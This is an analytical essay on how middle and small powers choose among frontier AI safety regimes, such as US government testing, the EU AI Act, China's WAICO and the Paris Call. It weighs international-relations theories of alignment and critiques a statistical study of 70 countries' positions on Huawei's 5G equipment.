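# What determines which frontier AI safety regime middle and small powers adopt

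## AI safety regimes a country can join, and what joining means

A frontier AI safety regime is a set of rules, tests and access terms that a country accepts for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A country can accept one by law, by agreement or in practice. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so most governments choose among regimes that others have designed. A middle power is any state other than the United States and China that has real economic or diplomatic weight but does not lead in frontier AI. A small power is a state that can influence the terms on which suppliers offer it technology only by acting with others.

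Middle powers have more influence than small powers, but population is a poor guide to influence. In its call for research proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation counts Singapore as a middle power alongside Germany and Japan, and notes that Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together on a shared safety agenda. The foundation's examples include no country from South Asia, Africa or Latin America, though India and Brazil plainly fit the definition. Even the strongest middle powers cannot match American or Chinese AI alone, as Brookings argued in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), though together they may keep some freedom of choice.

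India illustrates the choice such a government faces. In July 2026, 29 countries met in Shanghai and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed. India sent officials to the accompanying conference but did not join WAICO. Meanwhile, Indian companies were adopting Chinese technology. India's World, in *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, describes start-ups that begin development on American frontier models and then switch to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Industry executives say the switch can cut deployment costs roughly tenfold. India is not close to having a home-grown alternative. It spent only 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees allocated to AI for the fiscal year ending in March 2026.

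### Rules, tests and access

A government has to decide whose rules to adopt, whose tests to accept, and whose models to use and on what terms. One decision need not determine the others. India, for example, stayed out of WAICO, but that did very little to determine which models Indians would use.

A safety regime's rules are the duties it places on developers and deployers. Its evaluation regime determines who tests models, how they test them, and whose results count. Its access regime determines which countries, firms and officials may use or inspect a model, and who can withdraw that permission. A country could in principle combine parts of different regimes, for example by copying European law, relying on British test results and running Chinese models in its ministries.

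In practice, each decision limits the others. A government can test a closed American model only if the developer, and sometimes Washington, allows it, whereas any laboratory with enough hardware can test an open-weight model. Rules are also hard to enforce against a supplier that the country depends on. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that access to foreign technology, American or Chinese, "can be shut down overnight", as quoted by India's World. That is true of models that run on the supplier's servers, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The risk is lower with open-weight models, because a company that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it, although the developer may never release the next version.

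### The offers in December 2026

The main offers cover different parts of this ground, and most of them leave at least one decision untouched.

| Offer | Rules | Tests | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing and White House Accord | Voluntary commitments by six US companies | US government tests before release, partly classified | Developers and Washington decide |
| EU AI Act | Binding on providers that sell in the EU | Developers test; the Commission may run its own evaluations | Sale in the EU depends on compliance |
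| Network of AI security institutes | None | Shared methods and joint exercises | None |
| WAICO | Work on common technical standards | None announced | Training, joint projects, support for open-source models |
| Paris Call | Non-binding pledges | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| UN track | None binding | A scientific panel reviews evidence | None |

Other countries cannot join the US regime, which consists of arrangements between the US government and American companies. A foreign government takes part by trusting the outcome. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI tests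 models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Desmarais, 2026). Developers may provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Removing the safeguards lets testers measure what a model can do, whereas tests with them on mostly show how reliably it refuses.

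Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a second, mostly secret channel. National security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Developers who take part give the government access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. Liu wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors. The objection applies more strongly to foreign governments, which cannot read the benchmark or tell whether their own grid operators could ever qualify for early access.

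President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that these promises are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding" and reports that federal legislation could follow. Any gain in safety would also reach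 foreign users, since they use the same models, but the accord gives their governments no formal role, no audit reports and no one to complain to.

Of the regimes on offer, only the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, legally binds frontier developers. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the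 European Commission could begin enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The delays that EU lawmakers began to debate in late 2025 mainly concerned high-risk applications, which fall under a separate part of the law.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, that developers can use to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers only systemic-risk models. Developers who sign up to this chapter must define unacceptable levels of risk in advance and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

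An EU member state takes on all of this automatically. Because the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, Estonia and Malta do not need their own laboratories. A country outside the Union cannot join, but it can copy the law, or benefit without acting if a developer applies its European procedures worldwide. Either way, countries such as Indonesia and Canada do not receive the reports that developers file in Brussels.

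Governments that want to do some testing themselves can join the network of AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Some countries call them AI safety institutes. The US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten initial members. China was absent, although Chinese representatives had attended the international summits that led up to it, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. A member contributes a testing body and staff time. In return it gets shared methods, a part in joint testing exercises and working contact with more experienced institutes, above all the British one. Membership does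 not bring access to models. Britain's early access to frontier models comes from its own voluntary arrangements with developers, and other members are not entitled to share it.

WAICO requires even less of its members, at least so far. The founding agreement sets up a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards work for European standards bodies, lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the United Nations. Neither SESEC's paper nor the official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), mentions any duty to test a model, report an incident or buy from a particular supplier. President Xi Jinping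 announced benefits including 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and cooperation centres with the African Union, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and the BRICS group.

It is hard to say how much WAICO will matter. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), finds that little is known about its funding or how it operates. She thinks it looks mostly like a container for activities that China already runs with individual countries. But the members also intend to harmonise technical standards, a function listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), so a country that joins without obligations today could face them later. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that institutions of this kind shape what counts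 as good practice by training officials and convening governments. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents.

If Blablová is right, the models a country uses are a better guide to its safety regime than the bodies it joins. India's World cites figures from the marketplace OpenRouter showing that use of Chinese models exceeded use of American ones by 78 per cent in the last week of June 2026. Those figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they miss customers who buy directly from American developers. Blablová also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. A country that adopts those models takes on that weakness, and WAICO has announced no test that would reveal it.

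The French presidency issued the declaration *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November 2026, and the Canadian and Dutch governments also published it. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. Earlier talks in Paris had pointed to firmer commitments, with President Emmanuel Macron saying that participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026). The practical gain for a country that signs is the incident alerts, if other signatories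 share them.

Taking part in the United Nations' AI process requires no commitments beyond UN membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose annual report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. For a small power, this may be the only forum where it meets with both the United States and China. Secretary-General António Guterres argued for broad participation at the Shanghai conference, saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

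Pax Silica is a US-led partnership, begun in December 2025, to secure the supply chains behind AI. It is not a safety regime, though it often appears in lists of them. India's World describes it as the State Department's flagship programme on AI and supply-chain security. A government that joins signals whose chips and minerals it wants to depend on, but does not agree to test models or to recognise anyone else's tests. Membership is therefore evidence that a country is aligned with Washington, but not that it has adopted safety rules.

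### Four grades of adoption

Because the obligations are so uneven, it helps to grade "joining" in four steps. Signature means a government has put its name to a text. Domestic law means a court or regulator in the country could apply the rules. Working tests means a body has the staff, computing power and model access to evaluate frontier models, and someone acts on its results. Enforcement means an authority has fined a developer, delayed a release or blocked a model. An enforcement power that has never been used counts only as domestic law.

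A country can sign a treaty long before becoming legally bound by it. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, which signed on the first day, took 20 months to ratify it. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and the convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) shows no ratification by either.

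Whether a country signs also depends on who is asking. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, noted that France did not sign. Seven weeks later, France launched its own call. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that a country that did not sign opposes the content.

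Countries can also skip a step, as Britain has by setting up working tests without a statute on frontier models. The regimes also rank differently depending on the grade used to compare them. By signatures, WAICO is larger than the EU, with 37 members by August 2026 compared with 27, but it places no binding duties on frontier developers, whereas the EU does.

### Why 5G and nuclear power serve as evidence

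The record on AI is too short to show what drives these decisions. EO 14409, WAICO, the White House Accord and the Paris Call all date from the second half of 2026 or the weeks before it. Most governments have done no more than sign, and few have yet had to accept the downsides of a choice.

Countries have a longer record of choosing suppliers for two older technologies, 5G mobile networks and nuclear reactors. The United States pressed governments to exclude the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks, and some refused. Countries that buy nuclear reactors have chosen among a handful of supplier states for decades, and they accept inspections and conditions on fuel along with the hardware. Both cases resemble frontier AI in that there were few suppliers, a great power cared about the outcome, and the buyer remained dependent on the seller for updates, parts or fuel.

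The comparison has three weak points. A company can change its AI model in weeks, while a reactor stays in place for half a century. Neither industry has an equivalent of open weights, which anyone can download. A ministry usually decides about reactors, whereas thousands of firms choose their own AI models, as they have in India, often before the government has a policy.

Four factors could explain countries' choices. The first is economic dependence, which includes trade with a great power and lock-in, the cost of leaving a supplier once its equipment, software or staff are in place. The second is security alliances, since a state that relies on a great power for its defence may also follow it on technology. The third is domestic capacity, which determines whether a government can check a model itself or must rely on someone else's assessment. The fourth is standards bodies, which may settle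 technical methods before most governments have taken a position, leaving them less to choose. These factors can push a country in opposite directions. In India, price draws companies to Chinese models, but poor relations with Beijing and worry about its influence over critical technology helped keep the government out of WAICO.

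## Theories of why weaker states follow a great power

International relations scholars have theories for most of these pressures, but they developed them to explain alliances, trade and arms control. The predictions about AI regimes extend these theories, and could fail where renting a foreign AI model differs from, for example, hosting a foreign air base. Most of the theories explain why a government gives way to a stronger one, though pressure matters less in theories of diffusion and hedging.

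### Threats and patrons

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt argued that governments choose allies mainly in response to threats. A government judges the danger from another state by that state's total power, distance, capacity to attack and apparent intentions. It can then balance, by allying with others against the threatening state, or bandwagon, by aligning with that state. Walt found balancing far more common.

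Governments that fear the same state can resist or accommodate it, depending on their options. A government with credible allies and enough strength to affect the outcome gains by resisting. A weak and isolated one may do better to appease the stronger state and hope that it turns its attention elsewhere. In *The US Way or Huawei?*, Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) therefore drew two opposite hypotheses from Walt, one that feeling threatened by China makes a government more hostile to Huawei's 5G equipment and the other that it makes a government more accepting of it.

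A theory that says weaker states may either balance against a threatening power or join it can be tested only if it specifies in advance when they will do each. In the case of AI, governments that fear China and can count on allies would be expected to trust American tests and keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems. Those that fear China but lack allies would be expected to join Chinese-led institutions. A government that worries more about losing access to American models could balance against the United States by working with Europe or China.

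Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt had considered only states facing a serious external threat, not those that join the stronger side for gain. When Italy declared war on France in 1940, for example, it was not mainly seeking safety from Germany. The objection applies to AI because a government can want the training that China offers alongside WAICO without fearing China. If Schweller is right, the governments with the most to gain from such offers will join WAICO. Walt, however, found that foreign aid alone seldom creates alignment or gives the donor much leverage.

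Patron-client theory explains a weaker state's alignment by its relationship with a protector rather than by the threat it faces. Anthropologists first used the idea for chiefs who gave favours to followers in return for loyalty. Shoemaker and Spanier (1984, cited in E-International Relations' *Politics of Gratitude*) applied it to unequal states that negotiate over security. The patron promises to defend the client and backs the promise with troops and arms sales. In return, the client gives up some freedom in foreign policy. To keep the protection, it complies with requests on matters the patron cares about, above all dealings with the patron's main rival.

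This theory predicts that allies hosting American troops, including those far from China that feel no threat from it, will accept American test results and exclude Chinese models from government systems, but only where Washington treats the matter as important. Kim (2025) adds in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that a client state can sometimes avoid answering a repeated, burdensome demand without provoking punishment. This makes the theory harder to test, because an ally with no policy on Chinese models may be evading a request or may never have received one.

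### Trade and network hubs

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes another source of leverage, unequal dependence on trade. Both partners gain from trade, but the one that would lose less from a stoppage is in a stronger position to threaten one. Suppose a country sells a third of its exports to China, and those goods make up half a per cent of China's imports. A stoppage could put the seller into recession but would have little effect on China's economy. Knowing this, the seller's government may accommodate China without being asked.

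Christie and colleagues apply the argument to both great powers. Close trade with China should make a government more accepting of Huawei, and close trade with the United States should make it less so. If the same holds for AI, China's most dependent trading partners will join WAICO, or at least decline to restrict Chinese models. This assumes that a great power would link unrelated matters, for example that Beijing would buy less copper from a country because of its rules on AI.

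Trade can also reduce a country's exposure to pressure. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen describes Hirschman's "supply effect", in which governments stockpile resources and steer trade towards reliable partners. Pax Silica is an attempt to do this for the AI supply chain. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his earlier book, arguing that the weaker partner pays far more attention to the relationship than the stronger one does and works harder to loosen it. A dependent government may therefore comply for now while it looks for other suppliers.

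Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) shifted attention from pairs of countries to whole networks. Newcomers to a network tend to connect where others already have, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send payment instructions, had about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it had about 11,000 users in more than 200 countries, and a bank that left on its own would have lost its link to nearly all the others.

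A state with authority over a network's hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it also needs laws and agencies that allow it to give the necessary orders. The United States could obtain information from internet companies without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from the internet. In payments it could do both, as long as its allies agreed, because SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels.

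Hosted AI models are much like hubs, since customers' queries pass through the developer's servers and, as the June 2026 restriction showed, the US government can limit foreign access. The theory therefore predicts that countries that rely on hosted American models will accept American access terms, even if they have no alliance with the United States and trade little with it. Farrell and Newman exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network, and downloaded open-weight models nearly fit that description. So the theory predicts much less compliance from countries that can easily switch to them.

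### How the United States spread the non-proliferation regime

A great power can have leverage and not use it. Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) examines how the United States brought other countries into the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections meant to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024) contains four scholars' reviews of the book and Gibbons's reply.

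Gibbons sorts countries by how embedded they are in the American-led order, which depends on the interests and values they share with Washington. Highly embedded countries usually join a regime soon after routine diplomacy. Others need a personal appeal from the White House or a material incentive. Antagonistic states face coercion, which often fails. Gibbons thinks fairness mattered less than one might expect. In 1995 the United States secured the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although states without nuclear weapons received no legally binding commitments in exchange.

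The book describes coercion as rare. Nicholas Miller disputes this in Craig and colleagues, noting that the United States and Canada hinted that Japan could lose its supplies of nuclear technology if it did not ratify the treaty. Gibbons largely concedes the point and suggests that Washington coerces its closer partners in private and reserves public threats for other states. This brings the account nearer to patron-client theory, but it still differs in the weight it puts on American effort. Gibbons believes Japan might have joined sooner if President Nixon had taken more interest. Michal Onderco, another reviewer, adds that Washington would have struggled to win the 1995 extension without the European Union.

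For AI, Gibbons's argument implies that close US partners will adopt an American-backed regime early if the United States campaigns for it. So far the United States has had no safety regime of its own that other governments could join, so low adoption is weak evidence against the theory. If a long US campaign failed to win over close partners, that would be much stronger evidence against it.

### Copying and hedging

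Governments also adopt foreign rules without being pressured to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the best-known form of this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The European Union sets strict rules for a market that companies do not want to leave. Companies follow those rules everywhere if doing so costs less than making a separate version for each country. They then have less reason to oppose similar laws elsewhere, which makes those laws easier for other governments to pass. Farrell and Newman distinguish this kind of market power, which comes from the size of a country's economy, from control of a hub.

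How far the Brussels effect spreads AI rules depends largely on which duties a developer can confine to Europe. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so any safety testing of the shared model also helps users in other countries. But a developer can easily report incidents only to the European Commission, and it can also delay a model's release in Europe or leave out a feature there. The Brussels effect should therefore spread testing more widely than oversight.

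Other governments copy the EU AI Act to save effort. A ministry with two lawyers working on AI can adapt the EU's text much faster than it can write its own. To distinguish this motive from a desire for market access, researchers could compare countries' trade with Europe and the size of their regulatory staff. If exporters want market access, copying should rise with European trade, whereas an understaffed ministry might copy the Act even if the country's companies sell nothing in Europe. Such a ministry may also lack the people to enforce what it has copied.

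Hedging is the other alternative to giving way. Chong's *Revisiting Responses to Power Preponderance* argues that states have options besides balancing and bandwagoning. A government that hedges keeps ties with both great powers, or delays choosing between them, and so avoids depending on either. It may also get better terms, because each power has to consider what the other is offering. Schweller describes the extreme case as a "kingmaker", a state that stands between two evenly matched rivals and sides with whichever offers more. Few countries can do this. India's market is large enough to interest both Washington and Beijing, but a small power would usually have to bargain as part of a group.

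If a government is hedging between great powers, it should be joining overlapping bodies, avoiding binding commitments and getting better offers when another power competes for its support. Better offers are the most useful test, because almost any inconsistent policy looks like hedging in hindsight. A government that delays for years without getting better terms may just be undecided.

| Theory | What drives adoption | Predicted adopters | What would count against it |
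|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of threat | Fear of a great power, given the available allies | Threatened states with allies join its rival; isolated ones join the threatening power | Well-protected states accommodate the power they fear |
| Patron-client | Reliance on a protector | Allies hosting US troops back US positions | Such allies openly refuse a US priority and keep their protection |
| Trade dependence | Unequal cost of losing trade | China's most dependent partners accept its regime | Dependent and independent traders choose alike |
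| Weaponized interdependence | Control of a hub that others cannot replace | Users of hosted US models accept US access terms | Countries with ready substitutes comply just as often |
| Gibbons on US leadership | Shared interests, plus American effort | Close partners, soon after Washington asks | Close partners resist a sustained campaign |
| Diffusion | Market access or saved effort | Exporters to the EU; states with few regulators | Copying is unrelated to EU trade or staff numbers |
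| Hedging | Competition between two suitors | States that both powers want | Offers do not improve when a rival appears |

### Where the theories disagree

Marenta, an invented country, hosts an American air base under a defence treaty. China buys 40 per cent of its exports and the United States buys 8 per cent. Marenta's ministries use a hosted American model, while most of its companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. China invites Marenta to join WAICO. The United States asks it to stay out and to ban Chinese models from government.

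Patron-client theory predicts that Marenta will do as Washington asks. Hirschman's argument predicts that it will join WAICO, or at least refuse the ban. Walt's theory predicts that Marenta will side with Washington if it fears China and trusts the treaty, but that it may accommodate Beijing if it doubts that American forces would defend it. On Gibbons's account, Marenta's response depends partly on who makes the request and whether anyone follows up.

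Under Farrell and Newman's theory, the ministries have to accept American access terms for as long as they use the hosted model, but the companies can ignore those terms. A hedging government would join WAICO, keep the American model and send the proposed ban to a committee. Marenta's regulators might copy parts of the EU Act because the text was available, in which case an observer could not infer Marenta's loyalties from the copying.

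If Marenta stayed out of WAICO, both Walt's theory and patron-client theory could explain why, so its decision alone would not show which was right. Comparing Marenta with a country that had the same treaty and trade but was an ocean away from China would help to distinguish them. If that country felt no threat and still did as Washington asked, reliance on the patron would be the better explanation. A comparison with an ally that sold little to China would help to isolate the effect of trade.

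Even if these theories are correct, they leave the outcome open, because they give the direction of each effect but not its size. They imply that the alliance pulls Marenta towards Washington and trade pulls it towards Beijing. Marenta's choice depends on which pull is stronger, and neither Walt nor Hirschman says how many percentage points of trade would offset one air base. Gibbons makes the related point in Craig and colleagues that social-science theories are often probabilistic, so a single exception does not refute them. Estimating the strength of each pull requires data on many governments facing a similar choice, which Christie and colleagues assembled for Huawei.

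## Statistical evidence from 70 countries' positions on Huawei

Huawei was a rare test case for Christie and colleagues because the United States made much the same demand of many governments at about the same time. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo suggested that governments using Huawei's equipment could, in the worst cases, lose intelligence sharing and military ties. In August 2020 the United States launched the Clean Network, a programme whose members agreed to keep Chinese suppliers out of their 5G networks.

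The study covers 70 countries, the largest third of the world's economies excluding the United States and China. Each country's position on a four-step scale is based on three or four news reports, mostly from the year before 15 October 2021, found by searching Google News for the country's name together with "Huawei" and "5G".

| Step | Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
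| 1 | Full use, with no apparent restrictions | 18 | Hungary, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |
| 2 | Open approach, with full use likely later | 23 | Brazil, South Korea, Turkey |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or major operators avoid Huawei | 23 | Germany, India, Vietnam |
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden, United Kingdom |

Step 3 mixes public policy with business decisions. For about ten of its 23 countries, including Norway, Spain and Vietnam, the paper's appendix cites no government restriction, only operators that chose other suppliers. Step 2 has a similar problem. It groups Iran with South Korea because Iran had not started building 5G and so could not count as a full user.

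Even when a government acted, the effect could be small. Germany is on step 3 because of a 2021 security law, but *Evaluating Public Support for Chinese Vendors in Europe's 5G Infrastructure* (2023), from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), notes that the law had failed to reduce Chinese suppliers' 59 per cent market share. Another DGAP brief quotes the EU commissioner Thierry Breton, who complained in June 2023 that only ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude risky suppliers. Christie and colleagues had put 17 member states on steps 3 and 4 almost two years earlier. Their scale therefore measures how poor Huawei's prospects looked in a country, which depended only partly on whether the government did what Washington asked.

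### How ordered logit works

The four steps are ordered, but the distance from step 1 to step 2 need not equal the distance from step 3 to step 4. Ordered logit is a regression method for data of this kind. It assumes that every country has a level of resistance to Huawei that nobody can observe directly, and that three cut points divide this continuous level into the four steps. A country below the lowest cut point is on step 1, a country between the lowest and the next is on step 2, and so on. The method estimates the coefficients and cut points that make the countries' actual positions most probable.

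For any cut point, the model has the form

ln(odds of being above the cut point) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … − cut point

where each x is a characteristic of the country, such as whether it has a US alliance, and each b is that characteristic's coefficient. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a chance of 80 per cent is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Because the left side is a logarithm, raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the number that multiplies the odds when the characteristic rises by one unit. The coefficient for a US alliance is 1.048, and e to the power 1.048 is about 2.85.

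According to the model, a country with no US alliance and average values on the other security measures has a 40.7 per cent chance of full use and a 59.3 per cent chance of some stricter position, so the odds of a stricter position are 1.46 to 1. An alliance multiplies those odds by 2.85, to about 4.2 to 1, which is a chance of 81 per cent. That leaves 19 per cent for full use, close to the reported 20.4 per cent. The same multiplier applies at every cut point, including the one for a full ban, but full bans were so rare that the chance of one rises only from 2.1 to 6.0 per cent.

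### Security ties

Christie and colleagues measured each country's reliance on the United States by whether it was a US ally, how many American troops it hosted in June 2021, and the American share of its arms imports from 2015 to 2020. All three measures were associated with a more restrictive position on Huawei. Each probability below reflects a change in one measure, with the other two held at their averages.

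| Country | Chance of full use | Chance of full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No US alliance | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| US alliance | 20.4% | 6.0% |
| Fewest US troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most US troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms from the US | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest US share of arms imports | 7.5% | 18.1% |

The troop figures compare the two ends of the range, and no government ever moves from one to the other. A tenfold difference in troops is more realistic, and it multiplies the odds of a more restrictive position by about 1.9. This follows from the coefficient of 0.283 on the logarithm of troop numbers. The paper does not state the logarithm's base, but the predicted chances show that it is natural. They imply that the most and least garrisoned countries are about 9.5 units apart on the logged measure. With natural logarithms, that is a ratio of roughly 14,000 to 1, which is plausible because Japan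 hosts more than 50,000 American troops and some countries host a handful. With base-10 logarithms, the ratio would be about 3 billion to 1, which is impossible.

The alliance estimate is much less certain than the troop estimate. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a multiplier of 0.9, meaning a slight push towards Huawei, to 9.4. For ten times the troops, the interval is 1.2 to 3.1. Individual countries also depart from the pattern. Japan, Germany and South Korea host the most American troops, and they ended up on steps 4, 3 and 2 respectively.

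### Power and trade

A second model tested Walt's argument about threats. Countries with larger economies and larger military budgets tended to restrict Huawei more, and a country with twice the GDP of another had about 1.4 times the odds of greater restriction. Distance from Beijing had no detectable effect. Countries within 6,000 kilometres of Beijing seemed more accepting of Huawei, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

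Christie and colleagues suggest that stronger states can better withstand Chinese retaliation. That is reasonable, but a country's own GDP is an indirect measure of how threatened it feels, and they did not measure whether its government thought China's intentions were hostile. A country with a big market may also find it easier to attract Huawei's competitors.

The trade model included China's share of a country's imports, exports and total trade, and the United States' share of each. Only China's share of imports had a detectable effect. Each additional percentage point lowered the log-odds of a more restrictive position by 0.082, so a ten-point increase cuts the odds by about 56%.

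This effect is large, since it cuts the odds by more than half, although the paper describes it as small. But the evidence for it is weak. Five of the six trade measures had no detectable effect, and total trade overlaps heavily with imports and exports, which makes it hard to separate their effects in the model. The published standard error for Chinese imports, 0.012, is probably a misprint, because it would make this the most certain result in the study, while the paper reports only modest significance for it.

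Trade with the United States had no detectable effect on a country's position, but an effect cannot be ruled out. If the share of a country's exports going to the United States were 20 percentage points higher, the odds of a more restrictive position could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth lower to more than twice as high. The trade model covers only 52 countries, compared with 68 for the security model and 70 for the power model, presumably because trade figures were missing for the rest.

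### Security and trade were never in the same model

A model can show whether relying on the United States for defence matters more than trading with China only if it includes both variables. Christie and colleagues put them in separate models, arguing that a sample of 70 countries allows only four or five variables at a time, though their trade model has six.

The coefficients for alliance (1.048) and imports from China (0.082) come from separate models, so their ratio of about 13 is not a sound estimate of how many points of imports an alliance offsets. If America's allies tend to buy less from China, the alliance coefficient in the security model includes some of the effect of low imports, and the import coefficient in the trade model includes some of the effect of alliances. A single model with alliance, troops, GDP and imports from China would have stayed within the paper's own limit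 and come much closer to answering the question.

They conclude that patron-client theory gives the "most cogent explanation" of countries' positions, but the published measures of fit do not support that ranking. A log-likelihood measures how probable a model made the outcomes that occurred. It is negative, values nearer zero are better, and each additional country lowers it. The power model scores −106.7 with 70 countries, which is better than the security model's −111.4 with 68, even though the two extra countries lower its score. The power model has one more variable, but the usual penalty for that is a single point. GDP and military spending therefore predict countries' positions at least as well as the patron-client measures do. All three patron-client measures do point in the same direction, which is some evidence for the theory.

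Another problem is that the results table evidently reports a six-step version of the scale, which the paper mentions as a check, instead of the four-step version. The table lists five cut points, the number a six-step scale needs, instead of three. Its score of −106.7 is also too low for the four-step scale, because a four-step model with no explanatory variables would score −90.4 on these 70 countries, and adding variables cannot make the fit worse. This matters little for the size of the effects, since the predicted chances imply that an alliance multiplies the odds by 2.7 to 2.9, in line with the table's 2.85. The table may slightly overstate the significance of the four-step results, because the six-step results were generally more significant.

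### NATO, the European Union and existing suppliers

The study defines alliances broadly, including NATO members, strategic partners and "major non-NATO allies". The last is a legal status that makes it easier to buy American arms but carries no promise of defence. Pakistan and Argentina therefore count as allies just as Norway does. Sorting the 70 countries by their formal status in October 2021 shows how much this definition matters.

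| Status | Countries | On step 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO member | 20 | 18 |
| Major non-NATO ally | 13 | 4 |
| Neither | 37 | 7 |

Among NATO members, only Hungary and Turkey stayed open to Huawei. Only four of the 13 American allies outside NATO restricted it (Australia, Israel, Japan and New Zealand). The nine that stayed open include South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand, which all have defence treaties with the United States. The average effect of an alliance hides this difference between NATO members and other allies.

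Sixteen of the 20 NATO members also belong to the European Union, which had its own policy on risky suppliers. Of the 20 EU countries in the sample, 17 are on step 3 or 4, compared with 12 of the other 50. The EU could also make buying Chinese equipment expensive. *5G Toolbox in 2025*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, describes how the European Investment Bank refused to finance operators that had bought Chinese equipment, which hurt their credit ratings and raised the cost of their other loans. If such terms already applied in 2021, dependence on European money explains some of what looks like loyalty to Washington.

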